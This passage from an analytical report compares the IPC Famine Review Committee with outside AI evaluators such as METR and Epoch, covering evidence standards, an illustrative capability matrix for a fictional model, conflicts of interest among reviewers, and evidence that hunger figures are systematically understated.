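METR then looked for the cause and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

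Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the team said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

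The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The famine committee's Gaza report gave the main results from its unnamed sources, whereas readers of METR's assessment often have to trust METR on both the evidence and its interpretation.

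The published figures leave room for disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as both the best pace before AI helped much and the pace Anthropic would expect now without AI's help. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, since progress was about twice as fast as the earlier pace. But if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on the simplest reading other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be multiplying that pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is short of the required doubling.

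A panel would probably have needed the redacted evidence to settle the matter, but it could still have published a finding that the pace had probably doubled and that AI's share of the increase was inferred.

### Epoch AI's review from public evidence

Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much outsiders can do without special access. Anthropic had announced a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests.

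Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index of the ability to exploit flaws, then compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch concluded that Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws.

It also found two reasons why people had disagreed. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several older benchmarks were also so easy for both models that they could no longer show a difference. A panel would need to record which model version each piece of evidence is about, as the famine committee checks which people a survey covers.

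The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 major organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but companies had also suddenly begun to spend far more on searching for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. Epoch cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch therefore left open how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for a fixed cost, although the model did seem to raise fewer false alarms.

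The review is a good model for a panel in how it separates the two abilities and rates its confidence in each separately. Readers can also trace most of the figures to their sources. But many of those sources are the developers' own publications, so Epoch could check whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claim more easily than whether the evidence was right. Epoch published the review on 11 June, 65 days after the model's announcement. A panel that had to rely on public evidence would usually reach its finding after the release.

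### A matrix for an invented model

Company frameworks contain little that would help a panel combine evidence like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would still score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation.

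The famine committee's matrix is a simple alternative. The example matrix below uses made-up results for a fictional model, Heron. The threshold is the ability to carry out a serious cyber attack without human help, and Heron reaches it only if all three outcomes pass their cut-offs.

| Outcome and cut-off | Evidence | Who supplied it | Likely error | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds serious unknown flaws in at least 5 of 20 well-audited programs | 13 of 20 in one test; 12 of 20 in another, on different programs | Developer; government evaluator | Too low, because both teams limited spending | Reached, clear evidence |
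| Builds working attacks for at least half of a set of known flaws | 148 of 200 on a public benchmark; 68 of 100 on a private one | Developer; outside evaluator | Public score may be too high if Heron saw answers in training | Reached, clear evidence |
| Takes over a network with active defenders in at least 20% of attempts | No direct test; took over a simulated network without defenders in 6 of 10 attempts | Government evaluator | Too high for a network with defenders | Not measured, probably reached |

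The panel has to infer the third outcome. Suppose that in an earlier exercise, human defenders stopped a weaker model in half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If they did as well against Heron, its success rate would fall from 60% to 30%, which is above the cut-off. But Heron made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88% without defenders, and from 13% to 44% against them. The defenders might also do worse against a stronger model. "Probably reached" is a fair judgement, and a panel using the IPC's grades would find that Heron had reached the threshold with reasonable evidence.

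This inference is better supported than the one about deaths in Gaza, because the simulation does not depend on the benchmark scores in the second row. All the results could still share one error, since the developer supplied the version of Heron that everyone tested. If that version was weaker than the one the developer plans to release, every score is too low. That could easily undermine a finding that Heron is safe, though not a finding that it is dangerous.

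Without the simulation, the panel would know only that Heron can find flaws and exploit them one at a time. It would have no good basis for estimating how Heron would do against a whole network, so the right label would be "not ruled out". With or without the simulation, the panel should ask for a test against live defenders, with many more than ten attempts. With 100 attempts, a measured success rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the low end of the range would be about 21%, just above the 20% cut-off.

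## Independence and conflicts of interest

The government evaluator and the outside evaluator in the Heron example both depended on the developer for their copy of the model. Most people would still call them independent, and in some ways they are. The word can refer to at least five questions:

1. Who appoints the reviewers?
2. Who pays them?
3. Who controls the data they need?
4. Who controls what they publish?
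5. What could they gain or lose afterwards?

Reviewers can be independent in one respect but not in another. A university scientist who refuses a drug company's money still depends on the company if only the company has the results of its trials.

### Who appoints the famine committee

The Global Support Unit picks the committee's members when it opens a review. Governments and armed groups whose conduct is in question have no say in the choice, which is a large advantage.

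The unit's other roles are harder to defend. It can call a review itself, it leads the team that prepares the evidence, and its head chairs the committee. In Gaza it was closer than usual to the work under review. A national working group normally does the analysis, but according to the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), the IPC's own global initiative ran the Gaza analysis. The head of the Global Support Unit and a senior IPC adviser then co-chaired the review. Finding serious mistakes by the IPC's own analysts could hurt the unit's reputation.

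The committee has overruled national groups of analysts in Pibor and in two districts of Yemen. In June 2024 it also rejected the famine finding of FEWS NET, then one of the 19 organisations that govern the IPC. This is fairly good evidence that the IPC's leadership does not dictate the results.

The Committee on World Food Security (2023), a UN forum that also has an expert panel, has stricter rules. A separate committee selects the panel's leaders, who serve two years and can renew once. The famine committee's terms of reference set no such limit. Daniel Maxwell, Nicholas Haan and Peter Hailey were all members for the South Sudan review of early 2017, according to the NYC Food Policy Center. A four-year limit would have retired them by 2021, before the findings in Sudan and Gaza. The IPC would have lost much of its experience, but it would also have had to train successors sooner.

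The IPC advertised for new members in UN-Nutrition's *Call for expressions of interest* (2024), dated 21 November. The IPC promised to prefer candidates who would make the committee more diverse in nationality, gender, language and regional experience. The Gaza report names two newcomers, Zeina Jamaluddine of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Merry Fitzpatrick of the Feinstein International Center at Tufts University. Maxwell also works at the Feinstein Center, so the centre supplied two of the six outside experts.

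Alex de Waal, who published one of the fullest defences of the Gaza finding, also works at Tufts, though in a different school. This is not improper, and colleagues often disagree, but support from someone outside this small group would be more persuasive.

In a field this small, reviewers will sometimes have to judge their own research. The committee's list of key sources for Gaza includes a paper by Jamaluddine and colleagues that estimates how many deaths from injuries the health ministry had missed. The rules exclude people who worked on the analysis under review but do not mention people who produced evidence for it. The overlap probably did little harm here, because deaths from injuries do not count towards the famine cut-off, and a note in the report would have dealt with it.

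### The rule on ties to governments

The membership criteria in the committee's terms of reference require members only to have expertise, to have had no part in the analysis, and to be neutral to the outcome. They do not mention governments. The IPC comes closest to a rule on government ties in its call for members, under which members do not represent their employers during reviews and have no affiliation with the IPC's technical or governing bodies.

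Government employees have served on the committee. The NYC Food Policy Center lists Oleg Bilukha, a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a member for South Sudan in 2017, Tigray in 2021 and Sudan in 2024. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *IPC Yemen Famine Review* (2022) also names Bilukha. Bilukha was not a member for the Gaza review of August 2025.

Nothing in these records suggests that the US government influenced a review. But the written criteria would also admit a scientist employed by a government that was arming one side in the war under review, and the other side could reasonably object.

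WFP is more specific about the committee that oversees its management. Members must not have worked for WFP, or for a government's delegation to its board, in the previous five years. The IPC's present terms allow it to choose reviewers it recently hired for other work, and a similar rule would prevent this.

### Who pays for famine reviews

The IPC pays members for each review, and the fee does not depend on what they find. A review takes at most two working weeks, so the money is unlikely to sway a salaried professor. The IPC's own funding matters more to the committee's independence.

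The Irish Times' *How the IPC global hunger monitor determines famine* (2025) describes the IPC as an independent body that western countries fund. Israel tried to use this funding to put pressure on the IPC after the Gaza finding, but the committee kept the finding. Jewish News' *Israel demands retraction of ‘fraudulent’ Gaza famine report* (2025) reports that Eden Bar Tal, the director general of Israel's foreign ministry, threatened to ask the IPC's donors to stop their funding, and names the UK, Germany, the EU and Canada as donors. AFP's *Israel demands UN-backed monitor retract Gaza famine report* (2025) quotes Israel calling the report "fabricated".

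WFP, UNICEF, Oxfam and Save the Children help govern the IPC, and they all raise money for aid, which is easier when hunger looks worse. A representative of Action Against Hunger has chaired the IPC's steering committee, according to IFPRI, a food policy institute and IPC partner. National governments often have the opposite interest, because a famine embarrasses them. Outside experts are useful partly because they have less reason to overstate or understate hunger.

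### When FEWS NET left the partnership

The United States set up FEWS NET in the 1980s and paid for it through its aid agency, USAID. FEWS NET made its own forecasts with IPC methods and was also an IPC partner.

In December 2024, the US pushed for the retraction of a famine warning for northern Gaza, according to the NYC Food Policy Center. FEWS NET, which the US funds, had issued the warning and then withdrew it after the US objected.

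A month later, the funder did much more damage without objecting to any result. *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze* (Chase-Lubitz, 2025) reported that FEWS NET went offline on 30 January 2025, after the Trump administration froze foreign aid and ordered USAID's projects to stop work. FEWS NET also stopped being an IPC partner that month, according to the World Peace Foundation.

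The loss of FEWS NET was serious because the IPC could not easily replace its work. Egypt Independent explains that volunteers do the IPC's country analyses, whereas FEWS NET had full-time staff watching for the next crisis. Maxwell, a famine expert who used FEWS NET's data, expected the humanitarian community to feel its absence almost at once. The IPC was also losing American money. Devex's *After decades of progress, USAID cuts could blind the world to famine* describes the end of USAID as crippling both systems.

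Rules on conflicts of interest would not have prevented any of this, because they are meant to stop a donor from influencing a finding. They don't address a donor leaving reviewers with too little data to reach a finding.

FEWS NET (2025) announced that it was resuming work in time for a global update that June. It was now outside the IPC but still a US government system. In August it found famine in Gaza Governorate, while the US government was calling the IPC's report part of a "false narrative". FEWS NET was contradicting the government that funded it, eight months after giving in to its pressure over Gaza. Funding evidently lets a government apply pressure, but the pressure does not always work.

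The World Peace Foundation points out that Israel publicly attacked the IPC, but not FEWS NET, over Gaza. FEWS NET's agreement with the IPC's findings was also slightly stronger evidence than it would have been a year earlier, because FEWS NET was no longer an IPC partner, though it still used compatible methods.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

An AI developer usually chooses its own outside reviewers, or at least decides which to let in. OpenAI, for example, selected the four organisations it invited to work on its premises. Anthropic's trust can now approve the choice of reviewer for a Risk Report, which is a step away from this practice.

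An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explains that METR had run informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements or promises of access. METR has since produced a pilot Frontier Risk Report on the danger from AI agents used inside the companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Assessing the same risk at four rival companies is much closer to what a famine reviewer does across countries. But participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

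METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers or made at their direction. Its head, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has taken no payment from these developers for running evaluations. The European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models, pays METR for technical help, which provides a small part of its income.

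The main exception is free use of the companies' models. METR describes the amount as significant and uses it for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew it, METR's everyday costs would rise and that company's models would be harder to test. Free use is still a smaller problem than cash would be, since METR cannot pay salaries with it.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes its purpose as stopping AI companies from grading "their own homework". AVERI also takes model credits but no cash from the leading developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Unlike METR,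 it accepts money from the developers' employees. The Decoder reports that these employees contributed to the $7.5 million AVERI had raised, and that Brundage says they "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

They may well want that, but much of an AI employee's wealth can be in company shares, and a watchdog that depends on such donors has a reason not to damage the value of those shares. METR's rule is safer. AVERI's choice matters less for now because it is a think tank. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is trying to work out how to make outside audits effective and universal.

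Brundage expects some of the demand for audits to come from insurers and business customers. This could also change who chooses the auditor, since an insurer that refused to cover a developer without an audit could insist on an auditor it trusted. But insurers care about losses they would have to pay for, so they might have little interest in the risk of a disaster so large that no policy covered it.

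### Who controls the data

Famine reviewers receive the existing raw data but cannot make anyone collect more. National governments also often play a large part in the analysis. The Food Security Cluster's *Integrated Phase Classification* recommends that the government host the national working group where possible, with UN agencies and charities as members.

Haan, the committee member, told Reuters that government involvement can be the system's greatest strength, because it helps countries solve their own problems. Reuters also found that in three countries with severe food crises, governments or rebels had blocked or falsified information. Jeremy Konyndyk, head of the charity Refugees International, said the arrangement gives "a veto to any belligerent party" that wants to avoid a famine declaration. If a working group is reluctant to ask for a review, a partner agency can ask instead,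 but this doesn't help when a roadblock keeps surveyors out.

An AI developer has more control over the evidence about its model than anyone has over the evidence of a famine. People flee a famine and talk about it, satellites can photograph the fields, and several agencies record the food that goes in. An unreleased model exists only on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders may not know there is anything to review.

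The developer can also end an evaluator's access, which puts quiet pressure on evaluators because one that writes a harsh report may not get the material for its next. METR's recent work is a small piece of evidence that an evaluator can resist this pressure. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's misalignment case while its staff were still working with Anthropic's internal data for the second review, and the access continued. But one company's tolerance of criticism over a few weeks doesn't give evaluators a right to access, and Anthropic might have reacted differently to a finding that blocked a release.

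*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit, so a review based only on a company's public documents would not count. Altiorem's summary of the paper describes a scale of AI Assurance Levels that would show readers how much confidence to place in an audit. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. Labelling audits by level could stop a company from presenting a brief review as a thorough one.

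According to *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), AVERI also wants auditors to examine whole companies instead of single models. This matters for control of the data, because an auditor who can see how a company runs its tests has a better chance of noticing which results the company left out.

### Who controls publication

The committee does well here. FEWS NET explains that the IPC sends its conclusions to the national government. But the committee's own report still comes out alongside the working group's, so readers can see whether the two disagree.

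The committee and its support staff also decide which evidence to keep confidential. In METR's reviews, the company under review made that decision, and it could have vetoed the entire first review.

Some of this secrecy is justified because it protects dangerous methods and research that competitors could copy. But a confidentiality agreement broad enough to protect these secrets may also protect the company from criticism. A better agreement would let the developer remove specific facts but leave the reviewers free to publish their conclusion, their confidence in it and a description of what they could not discuss. METR published all three about Anthropic, but its independence would be more secure if the company had no power to block publication.

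METR publishes its reviews on its own website, including details of the advice it gave OpenAI on tests of the gpt-oss models and of what OpenAI did in response. The public can therefore see whether a company took the advice, which would not be possible with a private report to executives.

### What reviewers stand to gain or lose

Famine experts have little financial stake in a finding, but the IPC may hire them as advisers on its methods. The Global Support Unit chooses the members for each review, so it could leave a troublesome expert out of the next one. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and most members would still have a university post if it did.

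People inside governments have less protection. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the US government sacked USAID's inspector general the day after the office published a report on the danger to food aid during the freeze.

AI evaluators face bigger temptations. METR has to compete with the leading developers for staff, as Barnes writes. Its employees may have come from those companies, or may expect to apply for jobs there one day. This movement brings METR people who understand how the models are made, which outside evaluators badly need, but it also means that an evaluator may be judging former colleagues or a future employer.

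Shares are a more direct conflict. Suppose a former employee of a developer joins an evaluator and keeps $500,000 worth of the developer's shares. If a finding that a model is dangerous cut the share price by 10%, that person would lose $50,000. A ban on company donations would not remove this conflict. The evaluator would have to make its staff sell such shares, or keep staff who hold them off reviews of that company.

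Companies can also use equity to deter former staff from criticising them. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. A panel that recruits former staff of AI companies would need to ask those recruits what agreements they have signed.

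### Government institutes

Government evaluators avoid several of these problems because taxpayers fund them and developers do not appoint their staff. But a government may want its AI industry to succeed.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 on using AI in public services. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Department of Commerce, which exists to promote American business. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025, it asked it to test models and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The centre could therefore have to find that an American model is dangerous and also argue abroad that American models need fewer rules.

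Similarly, a government that hosts an IPC working group has knowledge and access that outsiders lack, but it also has reasons to prefer a mild result. The British institute has an advantage when it tests American models, because a bad result does less harm to British companies. It has also been willing to embarrass itself by publicly disclosing the incident in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. But it needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

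### Members' opinions

One of Israel's objections falls outside all five questions because it concerns what committee members believe, not who pays or appoints them. The Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Systematic Distortions in 25 August IPC Gaza Report* (2025) accuses members of "known partisan affiliations" and alleges that they had publicly expressed support for groups involved in the attacks of 7 October 2023 and for Houthi attacks on shipping.

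The committee's December statement, published by the IPC, does not mention the members' public comments. Leaving the accusation unanswered was probably a mistake. The IPC could have stated its rule on public comment and said whether it had checked that the members followed it.

An expert's politics cannot change the result of a survey, but they could matter more where a finding rests on judgement, as the one on deaths in Gaza did. The best evidence against a strong bias is that the committee did not find famine in four earlier reviews of Gaza, and in one of them rejected FEWS NET's finding of famine. People determined to accuse Israel of causing a famine would have had little reason to reach those conclusions.

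The committee's wording also invites criticism. Its August report calls for "maximum pressure to achieve a ceasefire" and says the time "for debate and hesitation has passed". Recommending action is part of the committee's job, and a ceasefire was an obvious way to get food to people. But readers still needed to be able to debate the finding on deaths. An AI panel would be easier to trust if it published its finding separately from any advice on how to respond.

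### The five tests

| Test | Famine Review Committee | Outside AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Partly passes. Parties to a war have no say, but the IPC's secretariat chooses the members and chairs the reviews. | Mostly fails. Developers decide whom to admit, though Anthropic's trust can approve reviewers. Government institutes choose their own staff. |
| Who pays them? | Partly passes. Fees do not depend on the finding, but the IPC relies on donor governments. | METR passes on cash but relies on free use of models. Government institutes pass, though their governments may favour the industry. |
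| Who controls the data? | Partly fails. Members see the raw data that exist, but warring parties can prevent new surveys. | Fails for unreleased models, because the developer can refuse or end access. Passes for tests of public models. |
| Who controls publication? | Passes. The IPC publishes the report, and the government concerned has no formal veto over it. | Fails where the developer can veto or redact, as Anthropic could with METR. The British institute published its own incident. |
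| What could they gain or lose? | Mostly passes. Members have little money at stake, but the IPC can offer them other work or stop inviting them. | Partly fails. Evaluators may want future access or jobs, and some may hold shares. |

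## Why severity gets understated

Conflicts of interest could push a hunger figure up, because aid agencies need money, or down, because governments dislike embarrassment. Donors mostly worry about exaggeration. Researchers interviewed 21 people who knew the IPC well, including analysts, donors and members of the Famine Review Committee, and found a common fear that its figures were too high. Nobody complained that its analysts were too cautious about Phases 3 and 4.

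Lentz, Michelson and colleagues analysed nearly 10,000 IPC assessments covering 33 countries from 2017 to 2023 and concluded that the IPC's figures were probably too low. Their study, *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, was published in *Nature Food*. The IPC had asked them for an evaluation in 2021, according to the University of Illinois.

The study covered ordinary country analyses, not the committee's famine reviews. Its sample contained only one famine, and its main test concerned the line between Phase 2 (Stressed) and Phase 3 (Crisis). It is still relevant to famine because similar working groups, using the same methods, produce most of the classifications that the committee checks.

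### Too many areas just below the line

An area enters Phase 3 (Crisis) when at least 20% of its people are in Phase 3 or worse, which signals to donors that it urgently needs help. Most working groups round this share to the nearest 5%, so the highest share they can report without classifying the area as a crisis is 15%.

Lentz and colleagues looked for "bunching", an unnatural pile-up of results on one side of a line. Economists use the same method to find people who report incomes just below a higher tax band. It works like this:

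1. Count how many areas the analysts put at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on.
2. Fit a smooth curve to those counts, leaving out the ones near the 20% line in turn so that a distortion there bends the curve less.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many areas would be at each share if the line did not exist.
4. Compare the estimates with the real counts.

The method assumes that the true percentage of people who are hungry varies smoothly across thousands of areas, since nothing about hunger itself would make one particular percentage unusually rare.

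| Share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Assessments compared with the curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The surplus at 15% is about as large as the shortage at the three higher levels together, as though analysts had moved areas from above the threshold to below it. Analysts who wanted to attract aid would have produced a surplus at 20% instead. The pattern also appeared in assessments that the working groups had not rounded, so rounding does not explain it.

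The researchers' figures do not support the further claim in their manuscript that 46% of the places in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or worse. If the curve predicts 100 areas at 15% and analysts put 146 there, the surplus is 46 out of 146, or about 32%. That share applies only to areas at 15%, and Phase 2 also includes many areas with less hunger.

### 227 million people or 293 million

The bunching test can only detect errors near the threshold, where the researchers estimate that the IPC missed about 16 million people. Their larger estimate comes from a different comparison.

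For 1,849 of the assessments, they had the survey results that the analysts had used. Each measure of hunger, such as the food consumption score, implies its own share of people in Phase 3 or worse. The researchers averaged these shares and compared the average with the working group's conclusion. The averages implied 293.1 million people in need, but the working groups had reported 226.9 million. The gap is 66.2 million people, or

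66.2 ÷ 293.1 ≈ 23%

of the higher total. The working groups reported less hunger than the averages implied in 25 of 27 rounds of analysis. By the researchers' rough calculation, bunching accounts for only about 6.5% of the gap, so nearly all of it arises away from the 20% line.

An average of the measures is a debatable standard. The IPC trains its analysts not to use one, because the same answer can mean different things in different places. Families who hope for aid may also overstate their hunger, and an analyst who allows for that will correctly estimate less hunger than the surveys show. In the Yemeni district of Abs, the committee accepted an estimate well below what one hunger index implied.

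Lentz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe true hunger. Their result held when they left out any one measure, so no single misleading measure explains it. But this check would not reveal whether respondents tended to exaggerate in all their answers.

General scepticism about survey answers would lower the figures everywhere, so it does not explain why they bunch at 15%. The bunching is therefore strong evidence that some analysts tend to choose low figures near the threshold, but 293 million is better read as a rough estimate.

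The researchers also found that the cautious working groups' estimates fell further below the average when the measures disagreed more. Analysts seem to choose the lower figure when they are unsure, perhaps because they fear being accused of raising false alarms, as the researchers suggest. Expected food aid could be another reason, but the researchers could test that only in Afghanistan, where the link was weak.

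### When it pays to raise the alarm

A simple formula explains how careful, honest analysts could end up understating a danger. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability *p* that a famine is coming. Staying silent has an average cost of *p* × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of failing to warn of a real famine. Warning has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). The analyst should therefore raise the alarm when

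*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a missed famine does society nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for a warning is a 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, chance of famine. Society would want a warning at that threshold even though nine out of ten such warnings would be false.

But false alarms and misses affect the analyst differently than they affect society. After a false alarm, donors may stop trusting the analyst and a minister may be furious. After a miss, many people usually share the blame. If a false alarm hurts the analyst four times as much as a miss, the analyst's threshold for warning is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. When the probability is between 10% and 80%, society would want a warning but the analyst would rather wait.

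These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how large the gap can be. To lower this analyst's threshold to 10%, an employer would have to make the analyst's penalty for a miss 36 times as large, relative to the penalty for a false alarm, as it is now. It would be easier to ask the analyst for a probability and let someone else decide when to act on it.

The IPC can report a risk of famine even when it does not expect one. A donor who thinks a 10% chance of famine is enough to justify action should act on that warning rather than wait for a famine classification.

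The formula leaves out some complications. A false alarm can make people ignore the next warning, which harms society as well as the analyst. A warning is also less useful if nobody is likely to act on it in time.

Successful warnings can also look like false alarms later, because the aid they bring prevents the predicted crisis. Analysts can then be blamed even though they were right. Michelson told UC Santa Barbara that if assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong".

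### South Sudan in 2020

The dispute over famine in South Sudan illustrates these personal consequences. The fullest account is Buchanan-Smith, Cocking and Sharp's *Independent Review of the IPC South Sudan* (2021). They interviewed more than 70 people and listened to recordings of the meetings. The US, the UK and the EU, which also fund the IPC, paid for the review after South Sudan's government asked for one.

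Relations were bad before the analysis began. The government had refused to endorse the IPC's results in 2016 and had not released an analysis in 2018. In 2017, FEWS NET and other members of the working group had disagreed about five counties, and two versions had come out.

The 2020 workshop opened online on 26 October with more than 100 analysts, and internet connections were poor. The main food survey dated from August, before the harvest, so analysts disagreed about whether it was still valid. The nutrition data arrived late. Because of Covid-19, mothers had measured their own children's arms while survey staff watched from several metres away.

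After three weeks, the group agreed on 73 counties but not on the other six, where members mainly disputed how many people were in Phase 5. The chair was a senior official in the agriculture ministry, which had an interest in the result. Many participants found the chair divisive and controlling, and the recordings confirmed that the chair used abusive language and was threatening toward some members. Some charities said little because they feared repercussions for their work in the country. The reviewers also heard that discussion of the evidence for Phase 5 had ended early because that evidence did not fit the story that South Sudan was "now at peace".

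The UN agencies were divided. WFP prioritized technical standards, while FAO's office in Juba, the capital, prioritized relations with institutions, including the government. Some agencies took different positions in Juba and at their headquarters.

The group asked for an outside quality check, and the Famine Review Committee then found that famine was likely in western Pibor. The committee relied partly on nutrition data that came from a recent vaccination campaign and that the government had not approved for use. FAO's office tried to broker a single joint report, which would have contradicted the committee. The government refused to accept the committee's finding.

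The IPC published the committee's report anyway on 11 December, and the agriculture ministry denounced it the next day. On 18 December the government released its own version of the analysis. The working group had been given 15 minutes to discuss it, and most members had not endorsed it. Four days later the IPC published a combined version that used the outside experts' figures for the six disputed counties.

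| | Government's version | IPC's combined version |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 5, October–November 2020 | 24,000 | 92,000 |
| Phase 4 | 2,102,000 | 2,039,000 |
| Phases 4 and 5 together | 2,126,000 | 2,131,000 |
| Phase 3 or worse | 6,348,000 | 6,301,000 |
| Phase 5, forecast for December–March | 11,000 | 105,000 |

The government's total for people in Phase 3 or worse was slightly higher than the IPC's. The two broadly agreed on how many people were hungry but disagreed about how many were in the worst phase, and therefore about whether any area would be mapped as a famine.

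This also limits what anyone can conclude from the *Nature Food* study, in which Lentz and colleagues found no undercount of people in Phase 4 or worse. A study that adds Phases 4 and 5 together could completely miss a dispute over famine. In South Sudan, the two versions differed by only about 0.2% on the combined total, but one count of people in Phase 5 was nearly four times the other.

Agreement on the other 73 counties was weaker than it looked, because some participants thought certain classifications were too low but accepted them to concentrate on the six worst cases. Small concessions like these could produce a widespread undercount without anyone ordering it. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues also heard, but could not easily verify, that analysts in some states had avoided drawing attention to areas close to Phase 5.

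They concluded that the breakdown came from both real technical disagreement and politics. Some analysts still doubted the finding on Pibor because they saw no signs of famine at the end of 2020 or in 2021. Others thought conditions there would remain near famine throughout 2021.

Most people the reviewers spoke to thought that aid had been too little and too late. Donors and large aid agencies told them that the slow analysis had contributed to the delay, though the reviewers did not regard the dispute as the main cause. In response to the famine finding, the EU's humanitarian office found another €33 million and the UK made £10 million available. A shared fund for South Sudan provided a further $50 million, more than half of it for areas in Phases 4 and 5, but this money reached aid groups only in August 2021, eight months after the finding.

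### Ethiopia and a warning withdrawn

Buchanan-Smith and colleagues expected similar trouble wherever a government was a party to the conflict, and gave Ethiopia as an example. In June 2021, before their review came out, the IPC had estimated that about 350,000 people in and around Tigray were in Catastrophe. The Ethiopian government did not endorse the estimate. As in South Sudan, the public saw the worst figures because the IPC was willing to publish them without the government's agreement.

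In December 2024 the pressure came from a donor, the United States. On 23 December FEWS NET warned of imminent famine in north Gaza. It expected that, unless Israel changed its policy, two to 15 people a day would be dying of hunger and related illness at some point from January to March. Knickmeyer (2024) reported in *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* that the US ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, called the warning "irresponsible". USAID confirmed that it had asked FEWS NET to withdraw the report.

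The technical dispute was about how many people were still in the area. FEWS NET had used an estimate of 65,000 to 75,000, which Lew said was out of date because thousands had fled. FEWS NET had written that its finding would hold even if only 10,000 people remained.

FEWS NET's forecast of two to 15 deaths a day appears to allow for the uncertainty about population size. At the famine cut-off, two people a day would die in a population of 10,000, and 15 in a population of 75,000. A smaller population would mean fewer deaths, but not necessarily a death rate below the cut-off.

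But USAID's question was still fair, because population also affects how long food lasts. Aid groups said only about a dozen trucks of food and water had reached the area since roughly October, and those supplies would last 10,000 people much longer than 75,000. USAID said it had raised the discrepancies before publication and that FEWS NET had not resolved them.

USAID asked for a retraction, although an unresolved question about population would normally justify a correction or a warning to readers instead. The US was Israel's main military backer at the time. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, accused USAID of letting politics interfere. Scott Paul of Oxfam America criticised the ambassador for undermining an expert agency but took no position on the data.

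FEWS NET confirmed the withdrawal and expected to reissue the report in January with updated data, according to Lincoln Daily News' *The US says it pushed retraction of a famine warning*. Even if USAID acted only on technical grounds, FEWS NET's analysts had learned that a disputed warning could put them in conflict with the agency that funded them. In the formula's terms, a false alarm now had worse consequences for them.

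### Countries that disappear from the total

A government can also keep a hunger figure down by preventing anyone from collecting the data. The *Global Report on Food Crises* for 2026 selected 65 countries and territories for analysis, but 18 lacked hunger data of adequate quality. That was the lowest coverage in ten years, according to Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*. The *Global Report* attributed the gaps to restrictions on collecting or sharing data, a lack of money and the low priority given to the work.

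Farming Portal estimates that about 44 million people were in crisis in the countries without usable data, out of 335 million in the full set. It describes this as nearly one in three, but 44 million is about 13% of 335 million. "Nearly one in three" better fits the share of countries, since 18 out of 65 is 28%.

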